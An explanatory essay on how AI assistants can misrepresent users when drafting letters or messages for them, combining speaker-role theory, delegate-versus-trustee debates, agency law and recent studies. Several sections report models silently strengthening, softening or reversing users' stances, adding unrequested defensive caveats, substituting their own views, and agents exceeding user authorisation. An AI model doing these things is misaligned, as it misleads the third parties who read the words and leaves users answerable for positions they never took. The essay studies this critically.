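# What faithful representation requires when an AI assistant speaks on a user's behalf

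## What it means to speak for someone else

To speak for someone is to produce words that an audience will treat as that person's own position. Lawyers do it in court, interpreters in hospitals, and ghostwriters in speeches and memoirs. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now do it too when they draft users' emails and complaints or argue their side, and some can send messages or negotiate without a person reading each line. Researchers call the wider field AI-mediated communication, which *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025) describes as the use of agents that alter, enhance or generate content on a person's behalf. Writing tasks, including editing and translation, made up more than 40% of work-related ChatGPT use between July 2024 and June 2025, according to figures cited in *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026).

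When one person speaks for another, the speaker is the representative, the person spoken for is the principal, and the person or body addressed is the audience. When an AI assistant writes for a user, the user is the principal. Older professions that represent people have rules about how far a representative may depart from what the principal said, and AI developers have begun to write their own into model specifications, the published descriptions of how their models should behave. Applying any of these rules requires a way to tell what counts as a departure.

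Suppose a tenant's heating has been off for nine days. She tells an AI assistant that she is unhappy and will "probably" leave when her lease ends unless the landlord fixes the heating, and she asks the assistant to write to the landlord. Even this ordinary request leaves the assistant to decide how annoyed to sound, whether to mention the law, and whether to keep the word "probably".

### Three roles inside one speaker

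In everyday talk, the same person voices the words, chooses them and means them. In *Footing* (1979, reprinted in *Forms of Talk*, 1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman named these three roles separately. The animator physically produces the words. The author selects the sentiments and the wording. The principal, a term Goffman borrowed from law, is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. The principal always speaks in some capacity. The woman with the cold flat, for example, writes to her landlord as a tenant.

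Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyzes a recorded conversation in which a woman, Ann, tells a story and repeats something her husband Don said. Ann speaks the phrase, but Don composed it, and her story presents him as responsible for it. Goffman's own examples include reading a deposition aloud and translating a speech as it happens. The translator interested him because the politician giving the speech has often committed himself to words that a speechwriter wrote, so three people have a part in the same sentence.

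An AI assistant separates the roles in the same way. It writes the tenant's letter, while she remains the principal. If she pastes the text into an email and sends it, she is also the animator. If the assistant sends the letter itself from her account, she is only the principal, and the landlord may read what was sent in her name before she does.

Larsen (2024), in *Når ChatGPT tager ordet* ("When ChatGPT takes the floor"), used Goffman's roles to study how it feels to have ChatGPT write on one's behalf. She asked three people aged 28 to 33 to have ChatGPT write an email for an invented situation, then interviewed them. Two had asked for changes to the first draft, one because they could not stand behind some of its apologies and the other because they wanted it to be less apologetic. By the end they thought the email reflected their views, but when they imagined sending it, they distanced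 themselves from its language. One had approved everything and still doubted that these were their own words. The sample was very small, and Larsen studied the participants' impressions rather than the emails, so nobody checked whether the emails accurately reflected their views.

*Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies the scheme to academic papers. It renames the author the "designer", because in ordinary speech "author" covers the principal too, and it lets several parties share a role. It argues that a scholar and a model design the text together, but that the scholar alone is the principal, since someone must answer for the claims if they prove false. A landlord needs someone to be answerable for a letter for much the same reason. But the argument depends on the human deciding what to keep and what to endorse. When an assistant sends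 a letter that its user has never read, she has made no such decision, but the landlord will still treat the letter as hers.

An intermediary can also end up acting as a principal. O'Driscoll and McGreal describe how the BBC, on legal advice, cut a phrase about a corrupt American president from its broadcast of a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. In their view, the cut made the BBC a joint principal of what listeners heard. An assistant that omits the tenant's threat to leave has likewise helped shape her position, but the landlord will attribute the result to her alone.

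O'Driscoll and McGreal would prefer a clean division in which the principal decides the meaning and the designer decides the form. Goffman's division is less tidy but probably closer to what assistants do, because his author chooses the sentiments as well as the words. The tenant has said that she is unhappy, but not whether the letter should open with the cold or with the lease, or whether she is irritated or out of patience. Whoever settles those questions decides part of what the letter means. O'Driscoll and McGreal partly concede this when they remark that people find out what they want to say by writing it.

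### Relaying, drafting, arguing and acting

A representative may fill in more of what the person left unsaid in some jobs than in others. Jobs differ in who reads the words before they take effect and in how much the representative gets to decide.

An interpreter relays what the principal has already said, putting it into another language with no say over the content. Hardly anyone can check the result, since the principal usually does not understand the translation and the audience does not understand the original. This is a good reason to keep the interpreter's discretion narrow. The assistant would be relaying if the tenant had written her own message and asked only for a Polish translation.

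A ghostwriter can take far more liberty with the wording because the principal reviews the draft and can reject it. The tenant's request appears to be of this kind. How well this protects her depends on how carefully she reads, and a fluent draft makes it easy to skim.

An advocate argues for an aim that the client sets, but chooses the reasons, their order and their emphasis. The advocate often makes these choices on the spot, in reply to an opponent, so the client hears many of the words at the same time as everyone else. A user who tells an assistant to "persuade the landlord to send someone this week" is asking it to be an advocate.

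A user who says "Sort this out with the landlord" is asking for an agent that can make and accept offers. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for a user, limits the agent's authority in each of its 1,764 paired scenarios, using two thresholds to separate the terms it may accept alone from those it must ask about. In 30% of situations, the simulated user tightens these limits partway through, so an agent that checks its instructions only at the start will overstep them. Deciding what a user has authorised in a given case is a matter for the law of agency.

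Software tends to blur these jobs. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) observes that most AI writing tools turn a user's input into polished output without preserving its meaning, and that even the interactive ones treat the model as a co-author when the user may need a faithful intermediary. A user may think she is dictating when the tool is composing for her. Users seem to care most about the step from drafting to acting. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of people using a general-purpose AI agent, gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that outsiders would see. A letter to a landlord would call for the same check, because it is hard to take back and an outsider reads it. When the students regretted delegating, it was more often because the agent had done something they had not authorised than because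 its output was wrong.

### Delegates and trustees

A representative with discretion has to decide whether to follow what the principal wants or what would be good for the principal. Political theorists have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives the standard terms. A delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people represented, while a trustee follows their own understanding of the best course. Edmund Burke took the trustee's side in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gives up his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

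An assistant acting as a delegate writes that the tenant will probably leave. If it acts as a trustee, it might omit that line because it judges that moving would be worse for her than two cold weeks, or that threats make landlords stubborn.

Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) shaped the modern debate, thought theorists should stop trying to reconcile the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that representatives need room to judge, that the people they represent need the standing to evaluate them, and that a representative who goes against those people's wishes should be judged by the reasons given. The same entry criticizes her for never properly explaining how to identify a person's objective interests. That gap is serious for an AI assistant, because a model can use its own opinions to decide what the user's interests are.

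In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues invented a hundred American voters and had four language models vote for them on policy proposals. In the delegate condition, the model predicted how each voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how a "yes" and a "no" would affect that voter's welfare over time and chose the option with the higher total. On contested issues, trustee votes that gave heavy weight to the long term moved towards the model's default, the position it took when given no voter to represent. Agreement with that default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

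On questions where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards expert opinion. But the models' defaults already matched expert opinion on every one of those questions, so the shift could reflect either good judgment or the models' own preferences. The experiment also used imaginary voters, yes-or-no votes and models that are now old. A letter gives a model's preferences many more places to enter than a yes-or-no vote does, but this experiment could not test whether they enter.

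When choosing wording, then, an assistant is safer starting in the delegate's role. Pitkin's demand for reasons still leaves room for the trustee's judgment. If the assistant's analysis counts against the threat, it can tell the tenant why and let her choose.

### The parts of a message

A delegate has to reproduce what the principal said, which is easier to check one part at a time. Liu and colleagues measure how often language models change a position when passing it on. They split a message into a proposition and a stance, and place the stance on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" so that they can distinguish a change in strength from a reversal. A letter like the tenant's contains more than a proposition and a stance.

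It reports the facts that the heating is off and has been for nine days. Her stance has a direction (she objects and wants a repair) and a strength (how firmly she holds that position). She gives the heating as her reason for being unhappy. The letter's tone could be anything from warm to curt. It also contains a threat, which applies only if the landlord does nothing and is hedged with "probably".

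Goffman noticed that listeners take a bare statement such as "The job will be done by three o'clock" as the speaker's direct intention, whereas "I think" or "I hope" puts some distance between the speaker and the claim. The tenant's "probably" gives her that distance. If an assistant deletes the word, the sentence reads just as well, but she has now promised to go.

Softening means making the user's stance weaker, vaguer or more conciliatory than the user stated it. An assistant can do that by using weaker wording, making a fact less specific, offering excuses for the other side or rewording a threat as a passing thought. Strengthening means making the stance firmer, more certain or more hostile, for instance by removing a hedge or adding a grievance. Refusing means declining to write some or all of the message and telling the user so. An assistant that leaves a threat out of a user's letter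 without telling her has softened it, whereas telling her lets her put the threat back herself.

Both kinds of change can occur in one conversation. In a chat transcript that the blogger Dennis Kennedy posted in July 2026, the assistant lists its own failings: rewording a claim without saying so, broadening it, qualifying it before examining it, and answering a stronger claim than the user had made. Kennedy remarks that it kept doing these things while it listed them. A chatbot's account of its failings under criticism is poor evidence of how it works, but the list is a useful reminder that adding a qualifier changes a claim, just as exaggerating it does.

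Many edits change only style, meaning the landlord would come away with the same beliefs about what happened, what the tenant wants, how much she minds and why, and what she will do next. If any of those beliefs would differ, the edit has changed her position, even if it changed only one word.

Some evidence suggests that an AI can make a person's messages more polite without changing the person's position. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which a language model rephrased people's messages in political discussions to be more polite and more validating. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and the participants' policy positions did not systematically shift. That is encouraging, but stable positions after a conversation do not establish that the partner read the same strength of conviction in the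 polite version as in the original. Tone may also affect what people think of each other. In another experiment the paper cites, AI-suggested replies raised trust between conversation partners, possibly because the suggestions used warmer language.

### Three letters to the landlord

A faithful letter for the tenant could be very short:

> The heating in my flat has been off for nine days, and I am unhappy about it. Unless you fix it, I will probably leave when my lease ends. Please let me know when someone can come.

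She never asked for the last sentence. It follows so plainly from the rest that few tenants would object, and one of Larsen's participants was glad of a courteous line that ChatGPT had added and that they would have forgotten. The softened letter goes further:

> I just wanted to mention that the heating has been off for a little while. I know repairs can take time, but I would be grateful if someone could take a look when convenient. If it carries on, I may need to think about my plans.

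And the strengthened one:

> The heating has been off for nine days. This is unacceptable and a breach of our agreement. If you have not fixed it by Friday, I will leave when my lease ends.

| Part | What the tenant said | Softened letter | Strengthened letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Heating off for nine days | Changed: "a little while" | Length of time unchanged |
| Direction of stance | Objects, wants a repair | Unchanged | Unchanged |
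| Strength | Unhappy | Changed: the complaint has become a mention | Changed: "unacceptable" |
| Reasons | The heating is off | Changed: adds an excuse for the landlord | Changed: adds a breach of the agreement |
| Tone | Plain | Changed: apologetic | Changed: hostile |
| Commitments or threats | Will probably leave at the end of the lease unless the landlord fixes it | Changed: "may need to think about my plans" | Changed: "probably" gone, Friday deadline added |

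Both letters preserve the direction of her stance, so they would both pass a check limited to whether she complains about the heating and wants it fixed. But either letter could harm her. A landlord with several repairs waiting will put the softened letter at the bottom of the pile, and if they later dispute how long the flat was cold, "a little while" will not help her. In the strengthened letter, she accuses the landlord of a breach, though she has said nothing about what her lease requires. That letter may also prompt the landlord to look for a new tenant. And if the heating comes back on Saturday, a day late, she will have said she is moving out, even though the repair would have been enough to keep her.

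## How far language models change what users mean

Several research groups have measured how often language models change a position in the ways the two altered letters do. Their results seem to conflict, since the models strengthened what people said in some tasks and softened it in others.

### Passing a stance through a model

Liu and colleagues asked a model to argue for a given stance, then checked whether the same model could recover that stance from the argument. In each trial, they gave the model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. The model wrote an argument of at most 100 words for that stance without naming it. In a separate call, they gave the same model only the proposition and the argument, and it chose the stance that the argument seemed to express. Each of the nine models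 wrote about 56,000 arguments, from 100 trials of every combination of 112 debate propositions and five stances.

For each proposition, the results fill a five-by-five table, the transition matrix. Its rows are the stances that went in and its columns are the stances that came out. The entry T(i, j) is the probability that stance i comes back as stance j, so each row adds up to 1. A model that never changed a stance would have 1s down the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average of the diagonal:

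SPR = [T(1,1) + T(2,2) + T(3,3) + T(4,4) + T(5,5)] / 5

Liu and colleagues then average this over all the propositions. Perfect preservation gives 1, and guessing at random gives 0.2.

Every cell off the diagonal counts as drift. Strengthening, which Liu and colleagues call polarization, turns "agree" into "agree strongly" or "disagree" into "disagree strongly". Softening turns a strong stance into a moderate one on the same side, or any opinion into neutrality. A stance can also flip to the opposite side, and a neutral one can become an opinion. The table gives the share of messages that changed in each of these ways, averaged over the five starting stances.

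| Model | SPR | Strengthened | Softened | Flipped | Neutral became an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .686 | .244 | .025 | .005 | .040 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .683 | .191 | .029 | .069 | .030 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | .673 | .122 | .062 | .078 | .065 |
| GPT-5.4 | .593 | .328 | .002 | .018 | .059 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .570 | .246 | .031 | .097 | .057 |
| Qwen3-A3B | .545 | .216 | .066 | .052 | .120 |
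| gemma-3n-E4B | .519 | .165 | .123 | .178 | .016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .514 | .174 | .097 | .103 | .112 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .438 | .158 | .087 | .180 | .137 |

No model reached .7. All nine strengthened opinions more than they softened them, even though all four opinions on this scale can become weaker and only the two moderate ones can become stronger. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, did worse than GPT-4.1.

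The average hides large differences between users. GPT-5.4 preserved "agree strongly" with a probability of .996, "agree" with .147, "neutral" with .703, "disagree" with .136 and "disagree strongly" with .982. These add up to 2.964, and a fifth of that is .593. But this calculation assumes that users spread themselves evenly over the five stances. Suppose instead that 40% of them agree, 40% disagree and 20% are neutral:

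0.4 × .147 + 0.4 × .136 + 0.2 × .703 ≈ .25

Only about a quarter of these users would have their stance preserved. GPT-5.4 strengthened 78% of the "agree" messages and 86% of the "disagree" messages, so about two thirds of this population would appear to hold a strong opinion that they do not have. The tenant, who is unhappy and will "probably" leave, is more likely to be misrepresented this way than a tenant who is furious and has already packed.

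### Errors in writing and errors in reading

A stance can change when the first call writes the argument or when the second call reads it. To find out which, Liu and colleagues had nine people label, without AI help, the stances of 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each starting stance. The majority label served as each argument's actual stance.

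People recognized all 20 of the "disagree" arguments as moderate disagreement. GPT-5.4 labeled all 20 as strong disagreement, so it had written the stance faithfully but then misclassified it. With the "agree" arguments, the error was in the writing. All 20 opposed abandoning AI, and one of them began with "AI should not be abandoned". The neutral arguments had errors in both writing and classification. People found that five of the 20 took a side, and GPT-5.4's label differed from theirs on 13.

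The complete reversal of the "agree" arguments is unusual, since GPT-5.4 flipped only 7.6% of "agree" messages across all 112 propositions. The reading errors may matter more in practice. A landlord who might have understood the tenant's letter correctly could think she is furious after reading only an AI summary of it. Individual readers matched the majority label 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4, although this comparison slightly favours the readers because each person's vote counted towards the majority. The study used nine readers and one proposition, so it can show that errors occur at both stages, but not how often they occur at each.

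### Attempts to prevent the drift

Most simple changes to the procedure made little difference. GPT-4o-mini started with an SPR of .570. Always taking the reading call's most probable answer gave .571, reversing the order of the options gave .584, and averaging five readings with shuffled options gave .569. Requiring the reading call to name the stance before choosing its letter gave .559 according to the detailed results, but .589 according to the main text. Instructing both calls to check and revise their answers gave .586. Adding three worked examples to each prompt gave .573, but the examples illustrated strong agreement, strong disagreement and neutrality, not the moderate opinions where the model most needed improvement.

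GPT-5.4 improved more. Instructions to check and revise raised its SPR from .593 to .613, and asking the model to check as an impartial third party raised it to .637. When Liu and colleagues also set the model's reasoning effort to medium, the SPR rose to .775. "Agree" survived 72% of the time and "disagree" 67%, while "neutral" fell from 72% to 61%. For the population of moderate and neutral users above, preservation would rise from .25 to about .68, leaving nearly a third of them misrepresented. Liu and colleagues did not test the higher reasoning effort without the checking instructions, so the instructions may have contributed little to the gain.

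The test also differs from ordinary letter writing. A hundred words leave little room to show how firmly someone holds a view, and a request for "an argument" encourages one-sided text whatever the stance. The scale has a single step between a moderate opinion and a strong one. The model received a label instead of the user's own words, so it had no hedges such as "probably" to keep or delete. The runs took place between January and June 2026, and developers have since released several newer generations of models. The finding most likely to hold in other settings is that models have the most trouble preserving moderate positions.

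### What readers infer about the writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with both writers and readers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from one of these three versions. The writers were told to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to what they had written themselves. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

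Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. Röttger and colleagues left out the AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, and still found that AI help made the writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale and more confident by 7.8. In the same paragraphs, it also made them seem friendlier, more optimistic, and less angry by 3.7 points. If the tenant's letter changed in this way, she would sound surer of her position and less annoyed about the cold.

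Apparent confidence rose most for writers who had sounded unsure. It rose 18.3 points for those near the bottom of the range and 2.6 for those near the top. The models also changed more when they had less material from the writer. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored on a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it saw bullet points, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. A user who wants to keep her position intact does better to give the assistant a rough draft than a few notes.

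Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for seeming clearer. Yet warning a new group of 669 writers about such effects did not make them edit or reject more of the AI text. In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The shift towards extremity was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

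Choosing among several drafts worked better. Röttger and colleagues trained two models on the readers' ratings and used them to pick the draft whose stance should seem closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the shift to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less confident and less clear than the unselected ones did, and people had liked the added confidence and clarity.

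Some users might even benefit from the distortion. Readers trusted AI-assisted writers with more money in a game and found those writers' paragraphs more persuasive, mainly where the AI had most changed how the writer came across. The writers were expressing political opinions with little at stake, and people may check a letter about their own home more carefully. The models also date from 2025.

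### Neutral essays and altered edits

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a language model wrote neutral essays more often. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to use GPT-4o-mini as much or as little as they liked. Of those 55, 27 were heavy users, who had the model generate a large part of the text. A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

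Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, which would produce some of the same difference. The result suggests but does not establish that the model made opinionated people neutral.

A second experiment avoided this problem by starting from finished text. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert commented. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, even when the prompt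 allowed only grammar corrections or minimal edits.

Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, and the models had also made the essays more formal, so distance alone does not prove that a position changed. In one of the paper's examples, however, the position did change. A student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the disadvantages, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason and deleted "perhaps", the same kind of loss as the tenant's missing "probably". It also made the passage more favorable to the technology, as Abdulhai and colleagues say the revisions generally did.

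The researchers also looked for similar effects in professional writing by comparing peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference. For about 9,000 papers, they paired a review that a detector had classed as human-written with one it had classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, 4.43 on average against 4.13, and were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility, but they commented less on clarity. Since nobody knows what the reviewers using AI thought of the papers, the comparison cannot show that the models misreported their opinions. It does suggest that reviewers who have AI write their reviews may also be letting it choose their reasons.

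### Added caution in newer models

Softening is easier to see in tests of more recent models. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers older than ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. Another model listed the claims in the original paragraphs and tracked what happened to each. GPT-4o softened 15% of the claims, either by weakening them or by limiting them to the conditions tested. GPT-5.5 softened 28% and GPT-6-astra 38%. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9%, meaning that its version denied the claim as originally stated or called it unproven. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. The retraction figures are rough because different tracking models disagreed about which claims had been retracted.

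How much the models changed the text depended largely on the wording of the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the models added no more unsupported caveats than the authors had used themselves, and they softened between 3% and 11% of the claims. Most of the prompts that mentioned review raised that share to between 14% and 33%. Prompts that named the concerns a reviewer might raise produced the most caveats. But when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of a reviewer, GPT-6-astra still added about 80% as many caveats as it did for peer review, and it retracted claims just as often.

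In another experiment, each model wrote a critical review of a paragraph and then revised it to answer the review. After one round, three GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. In one paragraph, the authors had written that their network had better stability properties, and the model changed this to say that they did not claim it.

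Much of this softening was justified. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's treatment of 58 claims, most of them apparent retractions, with the full papers. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The model had usually softened claims that the authors had overstated or explanations they had not tested. The added caveats were less useful. The students checked 60 caveats from three models, and both called 36 of them redundant. Four other readers saw either GPT-6-astra's cautious version of a paragraph or its polished one, never both. On average, they rated the authors' certainty at 3.38 out of 5 in the cautious versions and 4.35 in the polished ones.

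An author who asks for a paragraph that will survive review has arguably invited the model to narrow some claims. But a model that corrects a claim without telling the author decides both whether the claim is true and whether the author still wants to make it, which are separate questions.

Language models also add defensive statements to business writing. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short project drafts into "rigorous" reports for a supervisor. The reports kept 80% of the drafts' claims and added 59 defensive statements. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five, and the report added that delivering the technology would not show that the project had met its objectives.

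Telling the model to avoid defensive writing reduced the 59 defensive statements to seven, but 51 unsupported facts appeared in the reports. Telling it that it need not consider doubts absent from the draft left one defensive statement and preserved 96% of the claims. Chang's proposed system uses separate agents to raise objections, select the useful ones and write the report. It left two defensive statements and preserved 93% of the claims, so the one-sentence instruction did at least as well on both measures. However, the sample is small, and only a language model assessed the reports.

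*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models describe a user's situation accurately when they reply to that user. It has 500 scenarios for simulated conversations, each with five user messages and five replies. One of its ten rules requires the assistant to preserve the user's account without inventing, exaggerating, misattributing or dismissing anything. For example, an assistant breaks the rule if it calls a manager "traumatized" when the manager is frustrated because a colleague missed a deadline.

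In the 110 scenarios about users' feelings and choices, eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, broke the rule in an average of 2% of conversations under an ordinary system prompt. When the prompt told them to put accuracy first, the average rose to 15%, and every model got worse. Liao and colleagues' request for accuracy also led models further from what the authors had written. Developers who want accurate assistants may therefore have to specify that the assistant should also represent the user's position accurately.

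FIGS does not measure letters to third parties, and a good overall score would not guarantee a faithful letter. Pulipaka et al. also count it as a failure if the assistant drafts a demand that the colleague be fired over one missed deadline, but a delegate might write such a demand if the manager asked for it.

### Why models soften in one task and strengthen in another

The studies asked models to do different things with different material.

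| Study | What the model received | What it had to do | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A stance label | Write a short argument | Moderate stances became strong |
| Röttger and colleagues | A rating, bullet points or a paragraph | Write or improve an opinion paragraph | Writers seemed more extreme, more confident and less angry |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essay experiment | Whatever the participant typed | Help with an essay | More neutral essays |
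| Liao and colleagues | A finished paragraph | Make it hold up under peer review | Weaker, narrower or retracted claims |
| Chang | A short business draft | Expand it into a formal report | Added disclaimers and lost claims |

Liao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task matters, because they kept the paragraphs and models the same and changed only the request. Comparisons between the other studies are less reliable, since their models and measures differ as well as their tasks. A five-point scale cannot capture a new caveat unless the caveat moves the whole argument by a point, and Liao and colleagues' headline rates count weakened claims but not strengthened ones.

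How far a model changes the user's meaning probably also depends on whether the user supplied a stance. Liu et al. and Röttger et al. told the model which side to take, and it argued for that side. Participants in the happiness experiment could paste in the question without stating an opinion, and a model given only the question may well write a balanced essay.

Models may also make text more like what usually passes for good writing of its kind. Opinion pieces tend to sound convinced and scientific papers tend to sound careful, so this habit would make opinion pieces more forceful and scientific papers more cautious. This would fit Röttger and colleagues' finding that hesitant writers changed most, but none of these experiments tested it directly. If it is right, a model asked to "write a complaint" from a few notes might strengthen the tenant's position, while a model asked to make sure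 that the landlord cannot use the letter against her might bury her position in caveats. None of the studies measured what happens to a threat or a promise, the parts of her letter with the most direct consequences.

Röttger et al. and Abdulhai et al. both suspect that training on human preferences causes these distortions. Raters may favor text that sounds confident and well informed, and such training gives a model little reason to match what a particular user means. The writers' preference for distorted paragraphs fits this explanation, but neither group tested it by training models in different ways.

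A similar incentive could explain the caveats. When Liao and colleagues had AI reviewers score the revised paragraphs, deleting only the unsupported caveats lowered the overall score by 0.82 points out of 10. A developer who used such reviewers in training could teach a model to add more unsupported caveats. Liao and colleagues could not determine whether anything like this had happened to the GPT models.

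Other causes seem to lie in the text itself. Liu and colleagues noticed that stances often flipped when a proposition involved a ban or another negative, and that models sometimes misread cautious support as opposition. Chang found that mentioning an objection could bring it into the report. When the writing model was given a list of possible objections and told to ignore the unlikely ones, its writing became more defensive and answered an objection listed as only 10% likely.

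## What the user has authorised the assistant to say

Whether a change of stance wrongs the user depends on what she allowed. If a tenant asks for a tougher letter, the assistant does not wrong her by writing one. The law of agency deals with the more common case, in which the principal gave short instructions and the representative had to work out the rest. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduce most of the sections that bear on a letter like the tenant's. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its Restatements are not statutes, but American courts rely on them heavily. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its reporter, adds in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that agency doctrine may vary less between common-law countries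 than other legal subjects do.

### From a request to authority

The drafters wrote these rules for people, so suppose first that the tenant asks a neighbour to write to the landlord for her. Under section 1.01, agency arises when the principal "manifests assent" to the agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. They generally need no contract or special wording. The tenant keeps control and can give the neighbour new instructions or end the arrangement.

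DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, argues that this control makes an agent an extension of the principal. A trustee instead stands in for the beneficiary and acts in the beneficiary's best interests. Agency law therefore treats the neighbour much as political theorists treat a delegate. Even if he thinks the tenant would be foolish to move house, he has no right to leave out her threat.

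Under section 2.01, the neighbour has actual authority when he "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", that she wishes him to act as he does. His belief must be reasonable as well as honest, and it must rest on what she said or did, not on his own views about landlords. He must also hold it at the moment he acts. If the heating comes back on an hour before he posts the letter, and he knows it, his authority ends under section 3.09 because he should realise that she would no longer want it sent.

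Section 2.02 covers steps the principal doesn't spell out. The agent may take action "designated or implied" in what the principal said, and may do whatever is "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, illustrates the two extremes with a request to fix a car's brakes. The request covers using a half-inch socket, even if nobody mentions it, but hardly covers opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

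*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100 and does not name a carrier. The agent can reasonably choose a $95 service over a $75 one that has had recent problems. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

Section 2.02 also explains how to read an unclear instruction. If the agent knows what the principal meant, he must follow that meaning, even if she worded it oddly. Otherwise he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, in light of the context and his duty to act for her benefit.

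Custom is part of that context. According to a comment on section 2.02, a principal who wants something done presumably also wants the agent to take the necessary steps in the usual way. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that a US federal appeals court cited this comment in *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*. The court held homeowners to contract terms printed on the wrapping of shingles that their roofers had opened. Permission to do an ordinary job can thus commit the principal to things she never considered, which is a reason to read custom narrowly when the job is to speak for her.

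### What the landlord may rely on

Under section 2.03, apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) points out that this belief must be traceable to the principal. Suppose the tenant tells the landlord that her neighbour will settle everything to do with the flat, but privately tells the neighbour not to discuss the rent. If the neighbour then agrees to a small increase, the landlord can probably hold the tenant to it, because the landlord had no way to know about the private limit.

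The neighbour cannot create this power by himself. Apparent authority depends on the words or conduct of the principal, and anyone dealing with an agent must make reasonable efforts to learn how far the authority extends, according to material on jury instructions from the New York State Bar Association (2020). By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes "I am authorised to agree terms" has not proved that it is. But if the assistant writes from the tenant's own email account, the landlord does not know that a representative is involved and takes the words as the tenant's.

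Apparent authority protects the landlord, but it does not give the neighbour permission to agree to the increase. When he agreed, he bound the tenant even though he was disobeying her.

### Following instructions and passing on facts

Section 8.09 requires the neighbour to act only within his actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions about what he does on the tenant's behalf. DeMott calls the duty to follow instructions a distinguishing feature of agency law, and illustrates it with a 2016 case about Yahoo. A Delaware court held that the company's chief executive may have breached this duty by ignoring the board's directions on hiring a second-in-command. She may also have breached a separate duty by not telling the board about changes to that person's pay.

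Under that separate duty, in section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that she would want or that are material to the agent's task. But the principal can say that she does not want certain information, and the agent need not pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else.

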